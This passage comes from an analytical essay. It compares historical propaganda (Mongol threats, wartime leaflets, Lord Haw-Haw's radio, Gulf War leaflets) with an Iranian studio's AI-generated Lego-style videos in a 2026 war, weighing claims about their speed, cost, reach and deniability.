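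The exact words may not be Hülegü's. Al-Maqrizi wrote in the fifteenth century, and Aigle's *The Letters of Eljigidei, Hülegü, and Abaqa* (2005) notes that very few original letters from the Mongol rulers survive and that their authenticity is in question. The three letters she analyses went to Europe, so her findings are only a general caution about this one.

Qutuz killed the envoys and displayed their heads on Cairo's gates, according to De Re Militari's *Jumi’u’t-Tawarikh, The Battle of ‘Ayn Jalut (September 8, 1260)* (2013). This answered Hülegü but may also have been aimed at Qutuz's own hesitant commanders, who could no longer hope for good terms. Hülegü had meanwhile withdrawn most of his army to Azerbaijan. Historians disagree about whether he did so for pasture, because his brother, the Great Khan, had died, or for some other reason. He left 10,000 to 20,000 men behind, and in September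 the Mamluks defeated them at Ayn Jalut in Galilee.

In the invented example, leaders who believe both the threat and the promise should resist only if they are at least 85 per cent sure of holding out. Hülegü's departure greatly improved Egypt's chances, and his letter gave its rulers little reason to yield. Qutuz also had more to fear from surrender than an ordinary Egyptian did, because eliminating enemy rulers and nobles was, according to Gießauf, one of the main goals of Mongol strategy.

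### Threats and mockery in 2026

In the 2026 war, the White House's videos of American strikes came closer to the Mongol method than most of Explosive Media's cartoons did. Interaksyon's *Slopaganda wars* reports that one from early March mixed pop-culture clips with real footage of attacks. Emerson Brooking told the Reuters Institute that the subtext of such videos is a warning to obey or "we will do more of this to you". The explosions were real and the side that posted them could cause more, so the footage gave the same kind of proof as a ruined city in 1220. The videos contained no terms of surrender, but Trump was making demands elsewhere, such as the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz.

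Kelsey Atherton, chief editor at the Center for International Policy, reads the White House videos differently. Atherton told 404 Media that they are like jokes in a group chat, meant to hold supporters together and convince them that they are in the right. The available evidence about the intended audience favours this reading. For example, the White House's communications director put a cheat code for unlimited ammunition in *Grand Theft Auto* above footage of airstrikes, which is an unlikely way to threaten an Iranian general. A video can reassure supporters and threaten an enemy at once, but Brooking is interpreting the content and offers no evidence that anyone in Tehran learned something from the videos that the bombing had not already made clear.

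Iran also made conventional threats, mostly through other channels. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, cites claims in Iranian state media that the country could mobilise more than a million troops, and warnings of "historic hell" for American forces. It interprets them as an attempt to make escalation look more damaging. Unlike mockery, such threats depend on military strength, and the Middle East Institute in Singapore points out that Iran could not match its enemies militarily. Of the people in Juvayni's history, the townspeople of Zava, who jeered at a stronger force from behind their walls, most resemble Explosive Media. But they were shouting at the soldiers, while the studio addresses voters in the enemy's country.

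Some of the Lego-style videos do contain threats. Atherton sees a "heavy emphasis on missiles and revenge-weapons" in Iran's videos, and the studio's procession of the dead ends with a missile launch. The BBC's interview with the studio's representative, republished by Marketing Magazine as *We Spoke To The Man Making Viral Lego-Style AI Videos For Iran*, describes clips in which Iranian missiles destroy specific power stations, airports and industrial sites in the Gulf. Most of the real sites had suffered only limited damage. These clips could work as a warning to the Gulf states, since Iran had fired on those countries. They also exaggerate, as Baha-al-Mulk did with his 7,000 Mongols, and people who lived near an intact power station could see that it had not been destroyed.

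The most personal threat came in July 2026, after the US senator Lindsey Graham died. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* describes a cartoon in which a cloaked figure frightens Graham into a fatal heart attack. A medic then ticks "Lindsey" off a list. The next name is "Laura", and the caption reads, "Who's next?" Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, called it a death threat. The studio also made toy figures of the commentators Mark Levin and Ben Shapiro, the donor Miriam Adelson and the congressman Randy Fine, and the newspaper counts these as threats too. X removed the Graham video after it had received 1.9 million views, by the studio's count.

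The newspaper reads the cartoon as a claim that Iran killed Graham, but presents no evidence that Iran did. The studio pointed to one death and hinted at the next, as the Mongols did. But unlike them, it made no demand that Loomer could meet to get off the list, so the video was intimidation rather than an ultimatum. She still had some reason to take it seriously, because in 2022 American prosecutors charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser.

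## Speed and cost: from printed leaflets to generated video

The Mongols relied on refugees, riders and a few envoys to deliver their threats. Later propagandists had to write and print a message, or film one, and then pay to deliver it to an enemy. Al-Marashi writes that AI has "exponentially" increased the speed of such work, but he gives no figures.

His claim can be checked with two measures. Response time is the hours or days between an event and a finished message about it. Cost per message is the hours of work and the money each message takes, with the cost of making the first copy counted separately from the cost of delivering the rest. A leaflet is cheap to write but expensive to deliver, because somebody has to print a million copies and fly them over an army. With an online video, nearly all of the sender's cost is in the first copy, because the platforms pay to deliver the others.

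### Balloons and bombers

In September 1870, during the Prussian siege of Paris, the French balloonist Gaston Tissandier flew over enemy lines and dropped 10,000 copies of a proclamation in German. Italian airmen dropped leaflets over Libya in 1912, and both sides did the same on the Western Front in the First World War. In 1917 a German court martial sentenced two captured British airmen to ten years in prison for dropping leaflets, and the British went back to balloons for most of 1918.

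Crewe House, a propaganda department in London, wrote many of the British leaflets. Its deputy director, Campbell Stuart, described the work in *Secrets of Crewe House* (1920). For urgent news, the department agreed a timetable with everyone involved, and the whole process took about 48 hours. Staff wrote and translated the text, a commercial firm printed it, and workers at the department store Gamages attached the leaflets to slow-burning fuses. The army took them to France, filled paper balloons with hydrogen and let the wind carry them east. As the fuses burned, the leaflets fell a few at a time. Each balloon carried only 500 to 1,000 leaflets, so the two million or so that the British sent in July 1918 needed at least 2,000 balloons.

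Aircraft made it possible to distribute leaflets in large quantities. On Britain's first night in the Second World War, ten bombers dropped more than five million leaflets on Germany. Because crews threw the bundles out from high altitude, much of the paper drifted miles off target. In 1944 an American officer, James Monroe, devised a paper cylinder that held 80,000 leaflets and burst near the ground. By the end of the war, aircraft based in Britain had dropped about six billion leaflets on Europe.

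The Allies also became faster. From April 1944 the British journalist Sefton Delmer ran *Nachrichten für die Truppe* ("News for the Troops"), a daily newspaper for German soldiers that American aircraft dropped at night. His staff could use news they were already collecting for a radio station that posed as German. At its peak the paper printed about two million copies a day, enough to fill 25 of Monroe's cylinders. The Allies could therefore deliver news to an enemy army within about a day, but they needed a newsroom, a printing works and a squadron of heavy bombers. The work was also dangerous. In March 1945 British anti-aircraft gunners killed the squadron's commander, Earle Aber, by mistake as he flew home from a leaflet mission.

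### Twenty-nine million leaflets

The usual figure for leaflets dropped in the 1991 Gulf War is 29 million. It comes from the American military, which could count what its units dropped but not what Iraqi soldiers picked up. The figure is plausible, since at the common size of six inches by three the paper would weigh roughly 25 tonnes, a small load for an air force at war. A standard American leaflet bomb held around 60,000 small leaflets, so 29 million would fill about 480 bombs. Estimates of the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait range from under 200,000 men to more than 500,000, which works out to roughly 50 to 150 leaflets per soldier.

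Planning and approving the Gulf War leaflets took longer than printing and dropping them. American planners began work soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but by most accounts Washington did not approve their overall plan until December. Each design also needed Arabic translators and the agreement of Saudi and other allied officers, and the designers tested some on Iraqi prisoners and deserters. After these tests, they dropped red ink, which Iraqis associated with danger, and added bananas to a picture of food because Iraqis considered them a treat. The leaflets were then printed, cut and packed into bombs or into cardboard boxes that aircrews pushed out of cargo planes. Several hundred American soldiers worked on leaflets, radio and loudspeakers combined, so it is impossible to isolate the labour behind one leaflet.

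The planners could accept some delay because they often knew in advance what the leaflets would announce. Some leaflets warned a named Iraqi division that B-52s would bomb it the next day. After the bombing, more leaflets reminded the survivors of the warning. Explosive Media has no such control over events. Its videos often respond to something Trump has just said or done, so the joke goes stale if the studio takes a month to make one.

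### Donald Duck's tax return

In December 1941 the US Treasury asked Walt Disney for a film to persuade Americans to pay their income tax, which millions owed for the first time. Disney's staff worked day and night and delivered *The New Spirit*, about seven minutes long and starring Donald Duck, in a little over a month, which was fast for a wartime cartoon. Disney asked for $80,000, including the cost of prints for cinemas, but the House of Representatives refused to pay. That price works out to about $190 per second of film, or very roughly $3,800 at 2026 prices.

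Music was much quicker to produce. In *Der Fuehrer's Face*, another Disney cartoon, Donald has a nightmare about working in a Nazi munitions factory. The bandleader Spike Jones released its title song as a comic record in September 1942, and the song was already a hit when the film reached cinemas the following January.

Good animation was still slow to make with computers. *Building magic with LEGO*, in shots, describes a 3D film that took three months, although the Lego company supplied many of the digital models. According to LBBOnline, the film runs for seven minutes, so its makers finished less than five seconds of it per day. People who work alone on something simpler can be much faster. Tubefilter (2017) profiled the animator Jacobs, who recreated famous sporting moments with Lego figures. Each animation took 30 to 50 hours, much of it spent painting pieces by hand and moving them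 slightly between shots.

### How an AI cartoon is made

Explosive Media keeps a running list of ideas and starts each video with a script, according to AIChief's *Iranian Lego AI creators credit 'heart' for viral success*, a rewrite of a report by The Verge. The team uses the script to generate footage and a song, then combines them in editing software.

Generating the footage usually takes several steps. An image generator first produces a still picture of each character and setting from a written description. A video model then turns each still into a clip a few seconds long. Models tend to change details such as the toy Trump's face or tie from one clip to the next, so the makers reuse reference pictures and throw away clips that don't match. The song is easier to make because, as Social Media Examiner, a marketing trade site, explains, the user types a prompt, perhaps refines it, and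 gets back a finished track. An editor then cuts the clips to fit the music and adds captions.

Lego figures suit AI-generated video. The studio's representative told The Verge that the style "doesn't require extreme realism", so small errors matter less than they would on a human face. An unlicensed studio can also ignore the limits on how far a toy's limbs can bend, which the makers of an official Lego film have to respect.

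Nobody outside the studio seems to know which software it uses, according to 404 Media. The Middle East Institute, NUS, says Iran's cartoons and embassy posts relied on "off-the-shelf" AI models and consumer apps, but it doesn't name them or give prices.

Other studios' work gives a rough idea of the cost. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* describes a 30-second commercial from 2025 that cost less than $2,000. The agency Genre.ai made it for Kalshi, a company that takes bets on future events, by generating 300 to 400 clips and assembling the best with conventional editing tools. The director said the job took one person two or three days. At the same rate, a two-minute video would cost less than $8,000 and need 1,200 to 1,600 clips. Models have improved since then, and Explosive Media may pay much less.

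Making the videos does require internet bandwidth, which was scarce in wartime Iran. Mahsa Alimardani, a director at the human-rights group WITNESS, told McNeil that anyone in Iran with enough bandwidth to generate and upload such videos is cooperating with the government, "officially or unofficially". The studio has rejected claims of government ties. But if officials did give it a working connection during a national internet blackout, that was a valuable subsidy that its software costs would not include.

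Nobody has published an audited budget for the studio. Global Affairs Canada notes that it asks its audience for donations in cryptocurrency. The representative also named music sales and licensing as sources of income in an interview summarised by Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026). These sources of income don't show what a video costs to make. The videos are probably cheap, as the Middle East Institute says, judging by the size of the team and the price of similar work elsewhere.

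### The 24-hour claim

Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the studio as saying, "Working full time, we can produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours." NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them* gives the same figure and draws on an interview in The New Yorker. The studio told the BBC that it has fewer than ten people and told The Verge that it has about ten.

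Ten people working for 24 hours without sleep would put in 240 person-hours, so a two-minute video would take at most two person-hours per finished second. If they each worked an eight-hour shift that day, the total would be 80 person-hours, or 40 minutes of work per finished second. "Working full time" could also mean 24 working hours each, spread over three ordinary days. The total would again be 240 person-hours, but the response time would be three days.

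Even the lower figure of 80 is more than Jacobs spent on a stop-motion clip. The comparison is loose because his clips were probably shorter and simpler, but the AI videos still take a lot of human work.

The studio has an interest in sounding small and fast, but its output provides a partial check on its claims. Ars Technica reported more than a dozen videos by 10 April, 35 days into the Lego-style campaign. Ten people working eight hours a day would put in 2,800 hours over that period. Twelve videos would take 2,880 hours at 240 person-hours each, so the studio's claims about its size and speed are believable even at this highest estimate of the labour.

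The figure of 240 person-hours per video is harder to reconcile with The Jerusalem Post's report that the studio was publishing nearly every day. At that rate, a full-length release every day would require everyone on the team to work around the clock. Perhaps each video takes far less work, many of the releases were teasers and short clips, or the team is bigger than it admits. Sources also disagree on the number of videos, since Small Wars Journal counted only about ten as late as May.

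The 24-hour figure also excludes the time the team spent learning the tools. NDTV dates the first Lego-style videos to June 2025, which would have given the team about nine months of practice before the campaign took off. Global Affairs Canada, which reviewed the studio's own accounts, puts the switch to that style on 7 March 2026 and is more likely to be right.

| Message | Time to make and release | Labour or money |
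|---|---|---|
| British news leaflet, 1918 | About 48 hours | Writers, printers, packers and balloon crews |
| *Nachrichten für die Truppe*, 1944–45 | About a day | A newsroom, a printing works and a bomber squadron |
| *The New Spirit*, 1942 (7 minutes) | Just over a month | $80,000, including prints |
| 3D Lego film made without AI (7 minutes) | Three months | Unknown |
| AI-made Kalshi advertisement, 2025 (30 seconds) | Two or three days | Under $2,000 |
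| Explosive Media video, 2026 (2 minutes) | About 24 hours, by its own account | At most 240 person-hours for a team of ten; budget unknown |

### The ceasefire video

The most impressive claim about the studio's speed is the BBC's report that the studio released its April ceasefire video before any official announcement. An AFP story in The Standard, *Lego style memes troll Trump after fragile US Iran truce*, says the video came out shortly after news of the ceasefire, and McNeil also places the studio's "IRAN WON!" post after the announcement. The reporters may have meant different announcements or different uploads of the same video. An exact time for the first upload might settle the matter, but neither AFP nor McNeil gives one.

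Whichever account is right, the studio probably didn't make the whole video in response to the news. If two minutes of cartoon take about a day to make, a video that appears within hours of an announcement must have been mostly finished beforehand. Someone in the government could have tipped off the studio, or the studio may have prepared on its own. Trump's "Stone Age" threat was already public, and the video's scenes of a red button and a flying chair would have suited several possible endings to that week. The team could have added a caption at the last minute.

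In August 1945, American propagandists told the Japanese public about their government's offer to surrender before the government did. Japan made the offer on 10 August. On the night of 13 August, American bombers dropped leaflets on Tokyo with the text of the offer and of the American reply, which Washington had sent two days earlier. Kido Kōichi, the emperor's closest adviser, saw a leaflet the next morning and hurried to the palace, afraid of what the army would do if soldiers read it.

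### Did AI make the difference?

In 1940, radio already let a single broadcaster answer a head of state faster than Explosive Media can make a cartoon. 404 Media says the propaganda of 2026 differs in its "speed and scale", but the case for speed is weak if it means that nobody could answer an enemy so quickly before. On 19 July 1940, Hitler offered Britain peace in a speech. Sefton Delmer, who was about to make his first broadcast on the BBC's German service, went on air within an hour and told Hitler that the British would hurl the offer back in his "evil-smelling teeth". The government had not approved his reply, and some members of Parliament were furious.

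Still pictures were also quick and cheap. When Trump talked about "joint control" of the Strait of Hormuz, the Iranian embassy in South Africa answered with a photo of a car dashboard with two steering wheels. A person who finds or edits such a picture can post it in minutes. Even real Lego can keep up with the news if the model is small enough. Iain Heath, who builds Lego versions of internet memes by hand, told The Brothers Brick's *Bricks of questionable character* (2025) that he allows himself one or two days at most. After four weeks, he says, "the meme will be dead".

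Fast animated satire existed before generative AI. Around 2010 the Taiwanese company Next Media Animation became famous for computer-generated cartoons of the day's news, which it could finish within a few hours. But it had motion-capture equipment and a couple of hundred employees. AI seems to have let about ten people without an animation studio work almost as fast, and they could write and record a song in the same day.

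To illustrate Treacy's point about official approval with invented numbers, suppose that a leaflet needs ten days for approval, two for drawing and printing, and one for the flight. Instant drawing and printing would cut the total only from thirteen days to eleven. A small team that answers to nobody, or whose patron trusts it, can skip most of the ten days for approval.

Government offices can also move quickly if their superiors let them. Small Wars Journal describes how Iranian accounts seized on an image Trump had posted of himself as a Jesus-like healer. The Iranian embassy in Tajikistan turned it into a short video in which Jesus punches Trump into a fiery pit. It is unclear whether the ministry in Tehran suggests such themes or the embassies choose their own.

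Low cost alone was not enough to draw viewers. Explosive Media's Farsi clips of 2025 can't have cost much either, and few people watched them. AI seems to have given the studio an affordable way to make something people were more willing to watch. Others have since found the method easy enough to imitate, and Global Affairs Canada reports a growing number of copycats making similar Lego-style videos.

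## Reach: from foreign radio to social media

Al-Marashi contrasts "borderless" AI video with pamphlets, radio and television. The contrast works fairly well for leaflets, because someone had to fly them over the border, but poorly for radio. In the first winter of the Second World War, a German station broadcast to British homes every evening, and about two thirds of British adults listened at least occasionally.

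### Germany calling

Early in the war, Time magazine reported that German stations broadcast to Britain in English for up to eight hours a day. The best-known speaker was William Joyce, a fascist who had left London for Berlin days before the fighting began. British newspapers called him Lord Haw-Haw. He spoke from Hamburg and Bremen on medium wave, which ordinary household sets could receive. Joyce also worked on a station that was presented as British, but it used short wave, which only 38 per cent of British listeners had a set to receive. Briggs (1970), the historian of the BBC, found no evidence that this station ever had a wide audience.

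The BBC's researchers collected 34,000 interviews and 750 questionnaires to find out who was listening to Hamburg. At the end of January 1940, out of every six adults, one listened regularly, three listened occasionally and two never did, or just under six million regular listeners and about 17 million occasional ones. According to an interim report, about 16 million people heard a typical nine o'clock news bulletin on the BBC. If a talk followed, seven million of them stopped listening, and six million of those switched to Hamburg.

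These numbers still cause confusion. *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw*, Fox's study of wartime rumour, attributes six million regular and 18 million occasional listeners to Germany's covert stations, but the BBC report it cites was about the Hamburg station.

People had little else to do that winter, because the blackout kept them indoors and most of the fighting had yet to start. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft defences, complained that BBC bulletins were dull and that his men gathered round the radio for Haw-Haw, then went back to their games "without comment". When the BBC asked listeners why they tuned in to Haw-Haw, 58 per cent said his version of the news was so fantastic that it was funny, 29 per cent wanted the German point of view, and 26 per cent hoped for more news (they could evidently give more than one reason). Some may have called it funny to save face,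 since that was a safe thing to tell an interviewer in wartime. Fox argues that patriotism discouraged people from admitting how seriously they took the broadcasts.

The audience soon shrank, and by the last days of February it was a third smaller than a month earlier. On 10 May, when Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, 13.3 per cent of the population was listening. Briggs thinks that real fighting ended the boredom on which Joyce had relied. Fox says interest lasted until late summer and returned in 1942. Either way, a count from the first popular weeks would have been a poor guide to the rest of the war. The only official estimate of Explosive Media's audience likewise covers just its first month of Lego-style videos.

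### Jamming and prison

The *Decree on Extraordinary Radio Measures* (1939), issued by the Ministerial Council for the Defense of the Reich, made it a crime in Nazi Germany to listen to foreign stations on purpose. Offenders faced prison and lost their radios. Passing on news that might weaken Germany's defences was punishable by death in the most serious cases. The Gestapo relied heavily on informers and made more than 2,200 arrests in the first ten months. Many Germans also owned a cheap set, the People's Receiver, whose limited range made distant stations hard to hear.

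Governments could also jam a station by broadcasting something else on the same frequency. Germany, Italy and Japan did this regularly, but Time judged the results far from fully effective, because a determined listener can follow a voice through almost any noise. Broadcasters also learned to evade jamming, as one San Francisco station did by switching between at least five wavelengths when it sent programmes across the Pacific.

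Jamming sometimes disrupted broadcasts it wasn't aimed at. According to Hansard (1941), the record of Parliament, Britain's information minister agreed in February 1941 that jamming was spoiling the BBC's programme for the armed forces, even in London. He said the Italians were trying to jam the BBC's foreign-language broadcasts, which used the same wavelength at certain times, and that he had no practical way of stopping them.

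Britain did not ban listening to Hamburg and generally did not jam it. A magazine demanded jamming in February 1940, and that May the Ministry of Information's *Policy Committee* (1940) discussed reprisals in case Germany interfered with the BBC's wavelengths. According to a historical article on The Conversation, a listening ban would have contradicted what Britain said it was fighting for and outraged Americans. Officials asked people to turn Haw-Haw off instead. The Ministry of Information's *What do I do* (1940), a newspaper notice, advised readers to ask themselves, "Am I going to do what he wants?" The BBC also moved some of its most popular entertainers, such as Gracie Fields, to the slot after the nine o'clock news.

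The government prosecuted people who spread rumours. Sidney House, a clerk in Mansfield, told police he had heard Haw-Haw threaten that German troops would occupy local schools. BBC monitors checked their transcripts and found no such threat. House then admitted that he had picked up the story from passers-by and added Haw-Haw's name to give it more force. He paid a £10 fine. Haw-Haw's reputation had therefore spread further than his words, an effect that audience surveys could not measure.

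### The CNN War

Radio let a government speak directly to the enemy's public, but on television it usually needed the enemy country's broadcasters to air its message. Hanoi Hannah could reach American soldiers in Vietnam by radio, but their parents could see her on television at home only if an American network chose to show her.

Saddam Hussein faced the same obstacle after he invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That month Iraqi television showed him chatting to British hostages and patting a five-year-old boy, Stuart Lockwood. He presumably hoped to look kind, but Western broadcasters showed the pictures with their own commentary, and many viewers were appalled. In September President George Bush recorded a message for the Iraqi people, about eight minutes long, and Iraqi television broadcast it with a rebuttal. Saddam replied with a tape more than an hour long, but the big American networks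 used only excerpts.

The phrase "CNN War" owes much to the first night of bombing in January 1991, when three CNN reporters described the attack on Baghdad from their hotel room. Iraq had let the American cable channel set up a dedicated telephone circuit, which kept working after rival networks lost their lines. The most famous television report of the war therefore had only sound at first.

Iraq soon expelled most Western reporters but allowed CNN's Peter Arnett to stay. Iraqi censors checked his reports, and CNN told its viewers so. Saddam gave Arnett an interview in late January. The American military kept many reporters in escorted groups, reviewed their work and supplied film of bombs hitting their targets. Both governments could influence the coverage by controlling what reporters saw. But CNN's editors decided what to broadcast, and Saddam could not reach American viewers without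 them.

In 2026 Explosive Media could upload its cartoons without persuading an editor first, and viewers saw them as the studio had made them, with its own words and music.

### The Canadian count

Global Affairs Canada's estimate of at least 83 million users is for March 2026 alone. Its analysts think the real number was higher because platforms frequently removed the videos, and they put the likely total at 200 million. They do not explain how they reached that figure. The lower estimate is safer, because deleted posts or something else the analysts missed would have to account for another 117 million users, which is more than the lower estimate itself.

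TikTok brought in more views than any other platform on the study's chart, which covers only TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The studio was also active on X and Telegram, so if the 83 million figure comes from the same four platforms, it is too low for that reason as well.

The figure of 83 million could also be too high, because Global Affairs Canada describes it as "users" in some places and "total views" in another. A view is one play of a video, so if the 83 million are views and the average viewer watched three times, the audience was about 28 million people. Even a count of users would include people twice if they watched on both TikTok and Instagram.

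The analysts found that only 4 million views, or 4.38 per cent, came from accounts with internet addresses in Russia or Iran. The 4 million may be rounded up, since 4.38 per cent of 83 million is about 3.6 million. They conclude from this small share that Russian and Iranian state media helped the first video on 7 March but did little for the campaign afterwards.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study does not make clear whether the 4 million views were of videos posted from those countries or by people watching there. Many Iranians reach blocked platforms through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, and Iranian embassies also post from abroad. The location data suggest that most of the audience was outside Russia and Iran. The same study links the studio to Iranian officials, but the location data cannot show how much those officials helped it.

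Global Affairs Canada considers the videos likely the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of 2026, but Joyce may well have reached a larger share of his target population. The study does not give the number of American viewers. Even if all 83 million had been different Americans, which is very unlikely for videos that spread worldwide, they would have been about a quarter of the US population. Two thirds of British adults listened to Hamburg at least occasionally. The comparison is rough, because listening occasionally in 1940 is not equivalent to watching one TikTok clip in March. Still, these figures give little support to the claim that social media reached an enemy's public where radio could not.

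### The billion views on X

Reports about the videos also cite a billion views, a figure from a different study. In *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation, examined two networks of X accounts during the first month of the war. It collected data on 23 accounts in the first network, which it called BRICS4CLICKS, and 18 in the second, which it called Verified4War. Posts from the first group received more than 772 million views, and posts from the second received more than 370 million.

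Lego-style clips were a small part of this material. The most-viewed BRICS4CLICKS post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and the top post from Verified4War spread a false rumour that Netanyahu was dead. Many accounts posed as news outlets. Apart from some reposts by diplomats and state media figures, ISD found no evidence that a state ran either network. It could not tell whether the owners wanted money or had political aims.

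Global Affairs Canada nevertheless cites the billion as an estimate for "Iran's broader AI-driven operations", including cartoons in the style of Minecraft and Pixar. That is wrong, because ISD counted many posts that had nothing to do with AI and did not establish that the networks belonged to Iran. Adding the billion to the 83 million would also be a mistake, because X can count the same person again each time a post appears on their screen. Some of the networks' popularity was probably artificial as well, since 82 per cent of reposts by BRICS4CLICKS accounts and 91 per cent of those by Verified4War accounts were of posts from their own network.

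The academic Adam North gives an even larger figure in The Conversation's *Iran's AI memes are reaching people who don't follow the news* (2026), crediting Iran's meme campaign with "billions of views". He cites no source for it.

### What carried the videos

Explosive Media had few foreign followers in early March, but on TikTok and similar platforms a video can spread without them. A recommendation system picks most of what each user sees. It typically shows a new video to some people, measures whether they finish it or share it, and shows it more widely if they do. A funny cartoon with a catchy song suits this test well. The platforms have not published how many views of the Lego-style videos came from recommendations.

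ISD's study gives some idea of how this worked on X. ISD's analysts first came across both networks in their "For You" feeds, where X's software chooses the posts, and even received browser alerts about new posts. Most of the accounts had bought X's paid subscription, which comes with a blue tick. Bigger accounts spread the material further, and those with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to BRICS4CLICKS posts over 2,000 times.

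Verified4War also shared Lego-style clips that had first become popular through Iranian state media posts on X. This seems to conflict with the Canadian conclusion that state media hardly mattered after the first day. But ISD gives no view counts for these clips and does not identify their makers, so both findings could be right.

Journalists brought the cartoons to people who might not otherwise have seen them. Global Affairs Canada mentions coverage by the BBC, CNN and The New York Times. GB News, a British channel, reposted one of the studio's videos on TikTok under a caption about Iranian state television, and the copy drew a large audience.

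The British press had done much the same for Haw-Haw. A radio columnist at the Daily Express invented his nickname, and the BBC's director-general, Frederick Ogilvie, complained that The Times had printed the times and wavelengths of his talks. Advertisers used him to sell woollen vests and margarine. In June 1940 the Daily Mirror started an Anti-Haw-Haw League, whose members promised never to listen to him. It claimed 50,000 pledges within two weeks, but Fox thinks the campaign gave him more publicity. Still, GB News could pass on the whole cartoon, while a newspaper in 1940 could only describe a broadcast or tell readers where to find it.

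The war's unpopularity also helped the videos spread. According to RTÉ's *Slopaganda*, they found "fertile ground" in the United States and elsewhere and spread organically. If so, many people already wanted to share the videos that software and journalists were distributing.

North thinks humour brought the videos to people who do not follow the war at all. Emerson Brooking, whom he quotes, calls them "politically uninvested people". This would be a very different audience from Joyce's. The BBC found that, compared with non-listeners, people who listened to Hamburg were more politically aware, heard more BBC news and read more serious newspapers. But the BBC had interviewed thousands of people, while neither North nor Brooking cites a survey. RTÉ quotes a TikTok user who had not expected to be "getting my news from Lego videos" this year, but one comment cannot show what the typical viewer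 was like.

### Taking down the channel

YouTube removed the studio's channel, but not its cartoons. The date of the removal is uncertain. *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube* (Combs, 2026) reports that the studio said on 10 April that YouTube had taken the channel down "again". In AFP's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026), a company spokesman dates the suspension to 27 March. Perhaps YouTube removed the channel twice, and the studio was complaining about the second removal.

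The reason for the removal is also unclear. The studio said YouTube had objected to "violent content", while YouTube cited its rules on spam, deception and scams. The National (2026) points out that those rules cover anything from misleading thumbnails to the unauthorised use of other people's material, and YouTube did not say which of them the studio had broken. An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman responded to the removal by accusing the United States of trying to "suppress the truth".

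The ban seems to have made little difference to the studio's reach. AFP found other creators still sharing the videos widely on YouTube itself. Instagram blocked the studio's account for several hours, and when the account came back, the studio posted, "Look, we survived the ban." X later removed many of the accounts in the two networks ISD studied, but new ones had been joining throughout the study.

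Platforms could do more. Large companies keep digital fingerprints of known terrorist files and use them to block new copies. There is no sign that YouTube did this with the cartoons. Satire of a president is a much harder case than a terrorist recruitment film, and blocking every copy would have meant deleting news reports and posts by ordinary users. The companies still have some of the power that CNN's editors had in 1991, but they mostly use it after publication and leave many of the choices to software.

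The US government had meanwhile closed several offices that tracked foreign propaganda. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it. The Justice Department disbanded an FBI team on foreign influence in February 2025. In April, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, closed the center's smaller successor and accused it of helping to silence Americans. These offices could investigate a campaign, warn the public or alert a platform, but they could not remove a video, so their closure probably does not explain the cartoons' success.

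### Getting into Iran

The Iranian government imposed a nationwide internet blackout when the war began on 28 February. By 16 April it had lasted 1,128 hours and affected 99 per cent of the country. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, called it the longest nationwide blackout on record. The National concluded that much of Iran had probably never seen Explosive Media's videos.

*The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) puts the blackout at 88 days, which would mean it ended in late May. The government then restored access gradually. A month later, users said in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) that connections had become even slower and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to open, even through VPNs. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, cut Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of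 100 in 2026. Radio Farda, a US-funded Farsi broadcaster, reported that this put Iran level with China and Myanmar.

These restrictions made the propaganda contest very uneven. Americans were free to watch the studio's cartoons, as the British had been free to listen to Joyce. Netanyahu had much more trouble reaching Iranians. AI could make him appear to speak Farsi, but his audience was cut off from the internet. McNeil reports that the blackout would have made it difficult for American or Israeli messages to reach ordinary people, and no reliable count of Netanyahu's Iranian viewers seems to exist.

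A shutdown can be more effective than jamming because internet traffic usually has to pass through local cables and providers, and the Iranian government can order those providers to cut it off. A radio signal doesn't depend on infrastructure in the country it enters, so a German with a suitable set could listen to London in secret, at great risk. Some Iranians get around shutdowns with smuggled satellite internet terminals, which are illegal.

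Satellite television and radio can also get past an internet shutdown, although Iran bans satellite dishes and has often jammed foreign channels. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster founded in 1942, stopped most of its work after Trump ordered deep cuts to its parent agency in March 2025. Managers called some Farsi-language staff back when Israel attacked Iran that June. In April 2026, six weeks into the second war, Voice of America was still broadcasting in Farsi, but McNeil describes its staff as a skeleton crew.

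## Deniability: who is seen to be speaking

Specialists call propaganda white when the sender openly admits to being the source, grey when the source is unclear, and black when the sender names a false source. Voice of America is white by this definition because its name identifies the country behind it, though the station's journalists would object to the word "propaganda".

Iranian officials have used white and black propaganda too. 404 Media describes a white example, an AI-made parody of Pixar's *Inside Out*, set in Trump's brain, that Iran's embassy in The Hague shared under its own name. For black propaganda, *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (Alimardani, 2026) describes accounts that the authorities run while posing as dissidents, sometimes for years, before using them to mislead people. In January 2023, while protesters were trying to prevent two executions,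 a well-established "opposition" account announced that a notorious judge had been assassinated. Iranians and foreign observers were absorbed in the story while the executions went ahead. Explosive Media's cartoons are grey, because the studio says openly that it is Iranian and on Iran's side but is vague about who is behind it.

The colours describe only what the sender tells the audience. A state may have made a message, paid for it or directed its content, and officials can deny one of these while admitting another. In the twentieth century, Britain and the United States each ran a famous radio operation that hid its sponsor, though the two operations hid different things.

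### The Chief

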